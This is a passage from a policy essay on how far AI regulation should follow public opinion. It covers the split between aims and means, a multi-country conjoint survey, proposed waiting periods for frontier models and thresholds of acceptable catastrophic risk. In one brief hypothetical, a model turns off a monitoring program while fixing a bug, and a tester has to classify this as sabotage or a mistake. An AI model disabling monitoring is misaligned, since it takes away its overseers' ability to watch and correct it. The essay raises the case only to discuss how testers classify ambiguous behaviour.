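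AI companies and officials would be right to correct the public's errors, but they can't count on the corrections to be reassuring. Someone who learns that a data center will use less water than she feared may also learn that it will raise her electricity bill. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, forecasters expect residential rates to rise by up to 25% by 2030, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*.

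### Whether ignorance makes a fear irrelevant

Not knowing whether something is dangerous can be a good reason for caution, so the normative claim wouldn't follow even if the causal claim were entirely true of AI and a year of evening classes would leave most Americans unafraid. If Ruth, the bakery owner, finds an unlabeled bottle of clear liquid in her storeroom, she won't let anyone put it in the bread. Her ignorance causes her worry, which would vanish if a chemist told her the liquid was vinegar, but she is right to keep it out of the bread until she knows what it is.

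Ruth is in much the same position with AI. She can't test a frontier model, and the people who know most about each one work for the company that sells it. When she tells a pollster that she wants independent safety standards, she is asking for the equivalent of the chemist. She wants someone else to check partly because she doesn't know enough to do it herself, so it would be odd for Congress to ignore her for that reason.

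AI experts have already examined the technology, and most of them are hopeful about it. An official might cite their hope as a reason to discount the public's fear, but 56% of the same experts worried more about too little regulation than about too much. A government that discounts the public because experts know better should at least find out what the experts want.

Officials can't always wait for the public to learn what they know. Bodmer's group put the risk of deformity from the whooping-cough vaccine at 1 in 100,000 and noted that it caused considerable concern. A health minister with that figure, and good evidence of what the disease does to unvaccinated children, could reasonably keep offering the vaccine while trying to persuade frightened parents. The minister's case would rest on the measured risk and would be just as strong if the parents were well informed. Nobody has a comparable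 figure for the most capable AI systems, so an official who sets the public's fear aside is guessing what people would think if they knew more. The way to test that guess is to inform some of them and see what they think.

The normative claim that governments should ignore uninformed fears would also apply to uninformed calm. If ignorance explains why only a third of Americans expect truck drivers to lose jobs to AI, a government following this rule would have to ignore that lack of concern too.

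An official may still discount answers that rest on a particular error, such as the one about data centers and water, if she can show that the respondents hold the false belief and change their answers when corrected. It is much harder to discount the 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents who wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, because it isn't clear what false belief they would all have to share.

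## Dividing the work: the public sets aims, experts choose means

Safety advocates can also admit that most respondents know little about AI and deny that this matters, because the polls record people's values. No advocate appears to have published this argument in full, so the following version is a reconstruction:

1. Whether a policy is good depends on facts, such as what it would do, and on values, such as how much its effects matter.
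2. Experts can know the facts better than other people, but nobody is an expert on values.
3. Polls about AI report people's values.
4. So governments should take the aims of AI policy from the polls and leave experts to choose the means.

Even if nobody is an expert on values, it doesn't follow that the public should set the aims. No engineer could claim that her values should prevail because she knows more, but neither could the majority. Nobody is an expert on what color to paint a town hall, for example, and a town could settle the matter by voting, drawing lots or letting the mayor choose. Advocates also need the premise that when people disagree about values, everyone's should count equally.

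### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher John Dewey gave the best-known image of this division of work in *The Problem of Method*, a chapter of his 1927 book *The Public and Its Problems*. He wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy*, he was defending participatory democracy against skeptics such as the journalist Walter Lippmann. Dewey thought that if ordinary people couldn't tell the experts what they needed, government by experts would become an oligarchy that served a few.

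A family whose electricity bill rises after a data center opens nearby knows the harm from experience, like Dewey's wearer who knows that the shoe pinches. Someone who tells a pollster that AI might wipe out humanity is predicting what AI will do, not reporting a harm she has felt. Dewey also cared less about counting answers than advocates of polling do. He thought that how a majority forms its view matters more than the fact that it is a majority, and that the public's main problem was to improve debate and persuasion.

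In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a theory of citizenship in which citizens choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, and the rest of the state works out how to achieve those aims. The aims can include rights as well as outcomes, but they must be definite enough to guide policy. Citizens may not choose aims that would undermine democracy.

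Christiano accepts that some people are better than others at thinking about aims, but says that a society with so many different values can't publicly agree on who they are. This is easier to defend than the claim that nobody is an expert on values, and it is enough for the advocates' purposes. He also thinks the point of democracy is to give citizens equal power when they disagree, which supplies the advocates' missing premise. But he has in mind a whole process of collective decision-making in which people can hear each other's reasons, and a telephone survey is a poor substitute.

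The Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post *values only voting* (2017) points out that this division limits what voters may decide but not what the government may do. Christiano calls his own model incomplete. Citizens also need reasonable confidence that the government is pursuing the aims they chose, and this takes factual knowledge, which richer and better-educated people tend to have more of. Suppose Congress passes an AI safety law because voters like Ruth, the bakery owner, want one. To tell whether Congress has done what she asked, Ruth would have to know whether the law makes AI safer, which is the kind of question the division of labor was supposed to leave to experts.

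The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against leaving nuclear weapons policy to experts in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He called rule by a specially qualified few *guardianship*, after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*, and thought Americans had in effect lived under it in nuclear strategy. Guardians would need to know which ends are right as well as how to achieve them. A strategist may know how many missiles would survive a surprise attack, but that gives him no special authority on whether a government may threaten to kill millions of civilians to prevent a war. Dahl didn't conclude that citizens already knew enough to decide. He thought the moral and technical sides of such decisions were hard to separate, and spent much of the book looking for ways to make the public more competent.

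Dahl's argument applies only partly to AI. By 1985 people knew what a nuclear weapon does to a city, so they could argue about the morality of using one without first agreeing on much science. AI researchers still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and they can't settle that question by appealing to values.

### Choosing between imaginary laws

Most poll questions about AI mix aims with means, so it is hard to tell whether people hold clearer views on one than on the other. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report an experiment that separates aims from means. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, at least 2,000 in each. A survey company recruited respondents from online panels, using quotas for age, gender and education.

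Each respondent compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had three features:

- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

In this design, called a *conjoint experiment*, a computer combined these features at random, so safety proposals were no more likely than innovation proposals to come from governments or to apply internationally. If respondents chose safety proposals more often, the stated purpose must have been the reason.

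Respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This 12-point gap is about four times the gap between governments and firms, or between international and national rules. It also understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so respondents could not choose between safety and innovation. In the remaining pairs, they must have chosen safety by roughly 61% to 39%. By the same calculation, they chose governments over firms by only about 52.5% to 47.5%.

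The gaps varied a good deal between countries. A minus sign in the table means that respondents leaned the other way.

| Country | Safety over innovation (points) | Governments over firms (points) | International over national (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
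| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Safety led in every country, but in India and China its lead was small enough to be due to chance. The Indian and South African figures on governments and firms could also be due to chance, as could the American figure on international rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 who had none of these. The gap in favor of safety was 8.5 points smaller among the elite, and the gap in favor of governments was 8.6 points larger. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. But most of the experts who would choose the means of AI policy would come from the elite group. If they also chose the aims, they would probably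 give safety less weight than the public would.

### Whether people are surer of their aims

The experiment gives some support to the idea that people have firm aims and looser views on means. Respondents saw the three topics in random order, and their preference for safety was about as strong on the first topic as on later ones. Their preference for governments over firms was 4 points stronger on the second topic than on the first. Since it averaged only 2.9 points overall, they must have had almost no preference between the two at the start.

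Knowledge made a similar difference. About 3,300 respondents correctly answered three easy questions about AI, including one that asked them to pick the AI company from a list of four. They preferred safety about as much as other respondents did, but had a stronger preference for governments over firms. If aims depend on values and means depend on facts, knowledge should affect opinions on means more than opinions on aims, as it did here. However, the quiz was too easy to identify experts.

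A wide gap in support between options shows that people agree, however, not that they are sure. If half a country strongly wanted governments in charge and the other half strongly wanted firms, the gap would be zero. The overall gap is also small partly because opposing preferences in different countries cancel out. In China, respondents cared much more about who regulates AI than about what regulation is for. Lundgren and Tallberg interviewed people only once, so they can't tell whether the same respondents would still prefer safety a year later.

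Respondents' views on means weren't arbitrary, either. They favored international rules by 5 points for warfare but by only about 2 points for the workplace and policing. This makes sense, because one country's weapons endanger other countries and its office software usually doesn't. Someone with a settled aim could well choose different means for different problems.

The experiment also may not have separated aims from means as neatly as its design suggests. Most people want innovation for what it brings, such as medicines and higher wages, so innovation is partly a means. The survey introduced each topic with benefits as well as risks, but a man who chose safety "against AI harms" over "technological innovation" might have hesitated if the alternative had been a cure for his mother's illness. The question of who regulates AI is partly about aims, because some people would object to companies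 writing their own rules even if the rules worked well.

These results are good evidence that in most of the seven countries people would put safety first if they had to choose. They don't show that people would reject a policy that put innovation first. On average, respondents rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the middle of a seven-point scale. A legislator could count the preference for safety as one reason among others, but not as enough to rule out promoting innovation.

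### The experts' own value judgments

Experts can leave the aims to the public only if they can choose the means without making value judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner thought that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had needed to be that the test wouldn't start an uncontrollable reaction, and why they chose that level of certainty.

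Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. AI testers would then tell Congress how likely a model was to be dangerous, and Congress would decide whether that was too likely. Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough.

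Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, showed in a 2000 paper that such decisions come early in research. Researchers had fed rats dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and looked for cancer in their livers. Between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined the liver slides three times and got three different counts, because some slides were hard to classify. Counting every doubtful slide as cancer tends to exaggerate the danger, and counting none tends to understate it. An official who later reads the risk estimate can't tell how the pathologist classified the doubtful slides.

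People who test AI models sometimes have to classify ambiguous behavior. Suppose a model turns off a monitoring program while fixing a bug. The tester has to record this as either sabotage or a mistake, and the model's danger rating will depend partly on which she picks. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but may never take the place of evidence. On her view, the tester may not record whichever answer suits her.

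Rudner and Douglas are right that experts can't leave all the value judgments to the public, but Jeffrey's suggestion still works for the larger ones. Although the public can't vote on every small judgment, Congress can tell an agency which way to lean when it is unsure whether a model is dangerous. The public's preference for safety is useful evidence for Congress's choice, especially as the agency's staff would probably lean less toward safety if they made the choice themselves.

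### When respondents choose the means

The public doesn't stick to setting aims either. Pollsters ask about bans, licenses and off switches, and people answer without being able to judge what these would do. Apparent support for banning local data centers shrank when the AI Policy Institute also offered the option of a regulated data center. A ban is a means, so advocates who defend the polls as reports of values can't treat a majority for a ban as an instruction to pass one. The majority is at most a clue to what respondents wanted to achieve.

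An official who tries to infer people's aims from the policies they support has to guess. Three neighbors might all want to ban a data center, one because of her electricity bill, another because he thinks AI will take his job, and a third because she is afraid of AI systems that nobody can control. Cheaper electricity would satisfy only the first. An official could also attribute to the majority whichever aim suits a policy she already wanted.

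Questions that mention a drawback are easier to interpret. Independent safety standards are a means, but some people told Quinnipiac they wanted them even if that meant slower AI. Whether or not the standards would work, these people were willing to give up some speed for safety. Christiano includes trade-offs like this among the aims citizens should choose.

People may also care about a means for its own sake. Some of the people who told the Johns Hopkins researchers they wanted a right to deal with a human might want it even if the machine made fewer mistakes. An expert who overruled them on grounds of accuracy would be replacing their values with his own rather than correcting a factual error.

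### Taking apart a waiting period

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a rule specific enough to divide into value questions and technical ones. AI companies already use their models to help build better models, and he thinks it would be dangerous to let AI build its own successors without human involvement or understanding. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) therefore proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The general aim, as his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) explains, is to give risk prevention time to keep up.

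Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which Amodei says could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed training a model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

| Part of the proposal | Value question | Technical question |
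| --- | --- | --- |
| Having a wait at all | How long should people wait for AI's benefits in return for more safety? | How much would the wait slow AI down, and would that prevent accidents? |
| 60 to 90 days | How much safety work is enough? | How much safety work can researchers finish in that time? |
| "Significantly greater capabilities" | Is it worse to hold up a harmless model or to let a dangerous one through? | Which tests measure the relevant capabilities, and how often are they wrong? |
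| An agency that can lengthen the wait | Who should have this power, and who should be able to overrule them? | What evidence would show that a model needs more time? |
| A rule for American companies | How bad would it be if an authoritarian state took the lead? | How large is the American lead, and how much of it would the wait use up? |

Forecasters have already tried to answer one technical question, how much a waiting period would delay AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find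 that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is short because researchers would continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same group's model, so they don't confirm each other.

Defining "significantly greater capabilities" takes more than technical measurement, because testers would sometimes be unsure whether a new model was dangerous enough to hold back. Let *q* be the chance that it is, and suppose that holding back a harmless model does 1 unit of harm, while releasing a dangerous one does *h* units. Holding the model back is then the better choice when *qh* is greater than 1 − *q*. If *h* is 9, the agency should hold back any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous, and if *h* is 99, any with more than a 1% chance. Testers can estimate *q* and help predict what would happen after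 each mistake, but whoever defines "significantly" also has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other, which is largely a value judgment.

The polls give only rough answers to some of the value questions in the table. Most Americans would accept slower AI in return for safety, which favors having a wait. The polls don't show how much delay they would accept, and asking people to choose between 60 and 90 days would show very little, because the choice depends on what researchers could do with the extra month. The polls also don't give a value for *h*, although the preference for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's American sample suggests it should be greater than 1.

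Amodei's critics mostly disagree with him about facts. He opposes a pause partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and wants a pause as soon as possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful work and moderate caution are enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he should stop. All three could share Amodei's aims and still reject his plan because they think the danger is greater than he does, so a poll about aims can't settle their disagreement with him.

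If Congress passed the waiting period, it could fairly tell Ruth that it had slowed AI down, as she wanted. But she would not know whether a two-month delay was most of what she had asked for or hardly any of it.

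## How much risk is acceptable, and who may decide

Amodei and his critics could agree on how dangerous AI is and still want different policies. A patient might accept a 5% chance of dying in surgery to remove a fatal tumor but not to straighten her nose. Whether a risk is worth taking depends on the possible gains and losses as well as its probability.

### The break-even rule

A country can decide whether to build a new kind of AI by the same reasoning an agency uses to decide when to hold back a doubtful model. Suppose the country gains *B* if the AI works and loses *L* if it causes a disaster, and the chance of disaster is *p*. On average, building it yields (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is greater than zero only if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*), the highest chance of disaster worth accepting.

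Ruth, the bakery owner, and her brother Sam both believe an expert who puts the chance of disaster at 5%. Sam thinks the disaster would be 9 times as bad as success would be good, so he would accept a risk of up to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and would go ahead. Ruth thinks it would be 99 times as bad, so she would accept only 1% and would refuse. Neither has made a mistake about AI, and better evidence would make them agree only if it moved the estimate above 10% or below 1%.

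They might still agree to wait. Suppose a delay lowers the chance of disaster from *p*₁ to *p*₂ but means giving up *C* in postponed benefits. Waiting is better if (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*B* + *L*) is greater than *C*. For Sam, let *B* be 10 and *L* be 90. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4% is worth 1 to him, so he should give up as much as a tenth of the gain to get it, even though he already finds 5% acceptable. A majority for slowing AI down therefore doesn't show that most people find the risk unacceptable.

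Scholars who apply this kind of reasoning to AI get very different thresholds. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a hypothetical government that wants only what is best for its people should accept a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%, which amounts to counting the loss as about 356 times the gain. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers people alive today. In one of his calculations, a person has about 40 years left, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would extend this to 1,400 years. She stands to gain 1,360 years and lose 40, so accepting any risk below 97% would lengthen her life on average.

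Much of the difference comes from what each calculation counts as a gain. The economists count mainly higher consumption, which matters less as people get richer. Bostrom counts years of life and values the thousandth extra year as much as the first. He also leaves out everyone not yet born. Experts are the right people to ask whether superintelligence could extend life that far, but not how much a thousand extra years would be worth.

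### How safe is safe enough

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr inferred acceptable levels of risk from what society already tolerated. He reasoned that society had used trial, error and correction to reach acceptable balances between the benefits of its technologies and the deaths they caused. After comparing the benefits and death rates of different activities, he concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from things they choose to do, such as skiing, than from things others impose on them, such as power generation.

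In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) re-examined Starr's figures and argued that the results depended heavily on how the analyst handled the data. The risks people live with also don't show what they would have agreed to. Many smokers, for example, started before anyone told them smoking caused cancer. Trial and error, which let governments improve car safety after thousands of crashes, would not work if AI caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to correct the error.

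Economists use a similar method to infer the price of risk from wages. According to The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life*, American workers earned about $61 a year more on average for facing an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal accident. Together, 100,000 such workers earn an extra $6.1 million for one expected death, and regulators use figures like this to decide how much to spend on safety. The method suits small risks but not large ones. Few people would accept a 50% chance of death for $3 million, though the same arithmetic makes that a fair price.

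In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with a small online sample. Participants rated either the benefits or the risks of each item, then chose whether its risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be. If they chose "too high", they had to state how many times safer the item should become. They read in the instructions that this was "a difficult, if not impossible, task" but was comparable to voting on laws about nuclear power.

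Two qualities explained most of the differences in how risky things seemed. People *dread* risks that are catastrophic, fatal and frightening on a gut level. They also worry about *unknown* risks, which are new, delayed or poorly understood. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that the ranking of risks had hardly changed in 35 years, but that dread now had more influence. Neither study covered AI, but an AI catastrophe would presumably score high on both.

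Slovic argued in 1987 that experts mostly judge risk by expected deaths, whereas other people also consider whether they can control a danger, whether it could kill many people at once, and whether it threatens future generations. He saw some wisdom in these additional concerns. A thousand car crashes that each kill one person leave a country much as it was, but a single accident that kills a thousand people in one town may also destroy the town. Someone who dreads the accident more may have counted the deaths correctly and put a higher value on *L*.

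Fischhoff, Slovic and three colleagues argued in their book *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that people accept options, which have risks among their consequences, rather than risks in themselves. A 5% chance of disaster may be acceptable if every alternative is worse, and unacceptable if a small expense would halve it. The book examines professional judgment, past practice and formal analysis as ways of choosing a level of safety, and concludes that none is good enough alone and that each involves value judgments. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, also doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold. A pollster who asks what chance of an AI disaster people would tolerate therefore has to tell them what they would get in return and what else they could choose.

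### Whether fear distorts the answer

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks frightened people often ignore probability. He relies partly on a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18. The probability made much less difference to what participants would pay when the threat was a shock.

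Sunstein also argues that people who fear one danger overlook the dangers of avoiding it, as when someone afraid of flying takes a long drive instead. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he wants experts and cost-benefit analysis to keep public fear from steering regulation. In *Risk Within Reason* (1990), Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue that society overreacts to unlikely but vivid dangers, and to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, while it neglects the dangers of cars and diet.

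If people respond to AI as they did to the shock, we learn little about Ruth's threshold from her refusal at 5%, because she might also refuse at one in a million. A pollster could check by giving different respondents different probabilities. If the answers were the same at every probability, that would suggest people were ignoring the odds, although someone who thinks extinction is a billion times worse than success is good could take the odds into account and still refuse every time.

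Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues replied to Sunstein in a 2006 review, *Fear of Democracy*, arguing that people's reactions to risk express their idea of a good society. Someone who worries about gun accidents may also dislike a world in which people rely on guns for protection, while someone who worries about gun control may value that self-reliance. Regulators who treated such fears as errors would be overruling people's values while believing they were only correcting mistakes. Sunstein answered that a factual mistake is still a mistake, even if people's values explain why they made it.

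Both sides are partly right. An expert can correct Ruth if she refuses because she thinks a 0.01% risk is 5%, but she has made no factual error if she refuses because she doesn't want machines making decisions that belong to people. Kahan's argument doesn't help safety advocates who cite public fear as evidence that AI is dangerous, though. If people say catastrophe is likely because they dislike large technology companies, their answers are evidence about the companies' reputation, not about the chance of a catastrophe.

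People can apparently separate how good an outcome would be from how likely it is. Brauner, Glawe and Liehner (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate dozens of predictions about AI. The value people put on each prediction closely followed the benefits and risks they saw in it, with benefits counting for more, but had no clear relation to how likely they thought it was. This is some reason to think that pollsters could ask about *B* and *L* without asking anyone to forecast *p*.

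People tend to give much the same answer whatever the size of the harm. This tendency, called scope insensitivity, is a more serious problem for any threshold they state. In a study from the early 1990s, researchers asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

Suppose Ruth would accept up to a 1% chance of an AI accident that kills a thousand people in return for a cure for a common cancer. If she thinks an accident that kills a million is a thousand times worse, she should accept only about a 0.001% chance of it for the same cure. If she says 1% again, her answers are inconsistent, and Congress can't tell which to use. Experts may do no better, since knowing how a model works doesn't make a million deaths easier to imagine.

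But some apparent insensitivity reflects what people value. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most thought the bigger difference was between no catastrophe and the one that kills 80%. More people treated extinction as uniquely bad when the researchers told them to consider the long-term future. The value people put on *L* may therefore depend on whether they have had time to think about it.

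### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed

The break-even rule treats a country like one person who gets both the gains and the losses, but an AI company can gain much more than it can lose. Suppose it would make $900 billion if a new model worked and lose the $100 billion it is worth if the model caused a disaster. Under the rule, it should accept any risk of disaster up to 90%, even if everyone else would stop at 1%. Its executives would also die in an extinction, which gives them a reason for caution, but they may expect a rival to take the same risk if they don't.

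Gains and losses may fall on different people, even if the total gains are larger. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, appeals to the *separateness of persons*. A patient who chooses surgery risks her own life for her own benefit, but when a regulator weighs one person's death against another's profit, the person who dies gets nothing in return. Keating argues that avoiding serious harm has priority over providing benefits. He contrasts the cost-benefit standard with two stricter ones, one requiring a company to make an activity safe and the other requiring it to reduce the risks as far as is feasible.

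Yet risky activities can't all require the consent of everyone they endanger. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, and if each pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that people may impose a risk on someone if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Traffic may pass this test, since pedestrians also ride in cars and eat food that trucks deliver. The risk of an AI catastrophe would be harder to justify to Ruth. She might benefit from AI medicines, but she can't avoid the danger by refusing to use AI, and if a catastrophe killed her, nobody could compensate her or her family.

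A vote can partly replace consent. If Congress licenses a nuclear plant, residents who opposed it haven't agreed to the risk, but they had a say in who made the decision. Congress has much less authority to accept AI risks for people outside the United States, because most of the people an AI catastrophe could kill can't vote in American elections. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by someone who wants a ban on superintelligence, argues that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks but not the benefits. No existing institution could deliver that consensus, so strictly requiring it would amount to a permanent ban.

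Polls can't supply the public's consent to the risks of AI, because a respondent who says AI is worth the risk speaks only for herself. But if a poll finds widespread opposition, that is good evidence against a company's claim that the public has accepted the risk.

### "Strong public buy-in"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The institute's list of signatories includes political opponents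 such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama.

The second condition would let the public veto lifting the ban but not order anyone to build superintelligence, since scientists would have to agree too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, dismissed the Statement as too vague to turn into policy. The Statement doesn't specify which country's public has to agree, how large a majority is needed, or who would measure it.

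The Future of Life Institute's own survey of 2,000 American adults shows how much the level of public buy-in depends on its definition. The institute counted people as "bought in" to superhuman AI if they wanted it developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and 16% did. It counted another 64% as "not bought in", including the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and about 34% who would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. If scientists reached the consensus that the Statement demands, those 34% might approve. Together with the 16% already bought in, they would make up about half the country.

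The same survey tested people on what current AI systems can do. Of those who scored high, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI and 13% were. Of those who scored low, 49% were not and 23% were. Ignoring poorly informed respondents would therefore make buy-in harder to achieve.

If the companies persuaded 70% of the public with a year of commercials, many signatories would probably deny that the condition of buy-in had been met. They would then be asking for considered opinion, which an ordinary poll can't measure.

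Another objection is that people would die while waiting. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive today will eventually die. In his calculation, a person with a 1% chance of dying in the next year loses about 1% of the long life she could expect if the technology arrives a year later. Waiting a year therefore benefits her only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least about one percentage point. Early safety research might easily achieve that, and Bostrom sees a case for a short pause just before superintelligence, when researchers could learn the most from the systems they have.

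Waiting harms some people more than others, because a man with a terminal illness has far more to gain from faster AI development than a healthy woman of twenty. A national majority could outvote the people who most need a cure. Supporters of the Statement can answer that a sick man may risk his own life but not hers, and that the ban would still allow less powerful AI to do medical research. The second answer is stronger the more such AI can achieve.

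### Asking the public for a number

Recent polls have come close to asking how much AI risk people would tolerate. Public First surveyed Americans online for Politico on September 13–15, 2026. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought the risk was large or moderate. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) likewise reports that about two thirds see at least a moderate risk. But only 48% wanted to pause development of more advanced systems, while 31% wanted to continue.

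At least 15% of respondents must therefore have seen a moderate or greater risk without choosing a pause. Some may support a pause only at a higher level of risk, and others may think a pause would fail. Sputnik reports that when asked to choose between safety and national advantage, 43% would accept America falling behind to make AI safer, and 37% would accept the risk to keep the lead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

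None of these questions measures what probability of harm people would tolerate. "Moderate" might mean 2% to one respondent and 40% to another, and a person who wants a pause could have almost any threshold. A better survey would describe a benefit, give randomly chosen groups different probabilities and death tolls, and ask whether they would accept the risk, wait or refuse. If acceptance fell as the probabilities and death tolls rose, researchers could estimate thresholds. If acceptance stayed the same, Congress would know not to rely on any number people gave.

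Other industries already set numerical limits on risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The American aviation standard for failures that would prevent a safe landing is one in a billion per flight hour. Two Anthropic employees publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%, which is about 1% a year, or 100 times the British 1-in-10,000 limit. AI developers mostly avoid such comparisons by setting *capability thresholds*, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous but don't specify an acceptable probability of disaster.

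*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI policy lacks a socially accepted trade-off between risk and benefit, and that promoters of AI have filled the gap by appealing to an arms race. Companies don't seem eager to ask the public what trade-off it would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on consulting the public or regulators about how much risk to tolerate.

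Most experts don't think companies should decide alone how much risk is acceptable. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Letting companies set thresholds alone averaged −1.43, letting governments do so averaged −0.42, and using panels of governments, companies, academics and affected people averaged 1.08. The experts also wanted input from the public (0.66), though less than from academics (1.43), and some doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. On average, they were neutral (−0.02) on Starr's idea of matching thresholds to the risks people accept in everyday life.

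The experts were also neutral, at 0.00, on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a model's release, mainly because methods of estimating risk are unreliable. Congress could adopt Ruth's 1% limit and still not know whether to block a model whose risk one expert puts at 0.1% and another at 10%.

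## Whom the public should defer to when AI researchers disagree

Congress could follow the experts instead of the polls, which is simple enough when the experts agree. But if one expert puts the risk from a new model at 0.1% and another at 10%, somebody has to decide whom to believe, and most of the public and most members of Congress could not check either expert's work.

### How far the researchers disagree

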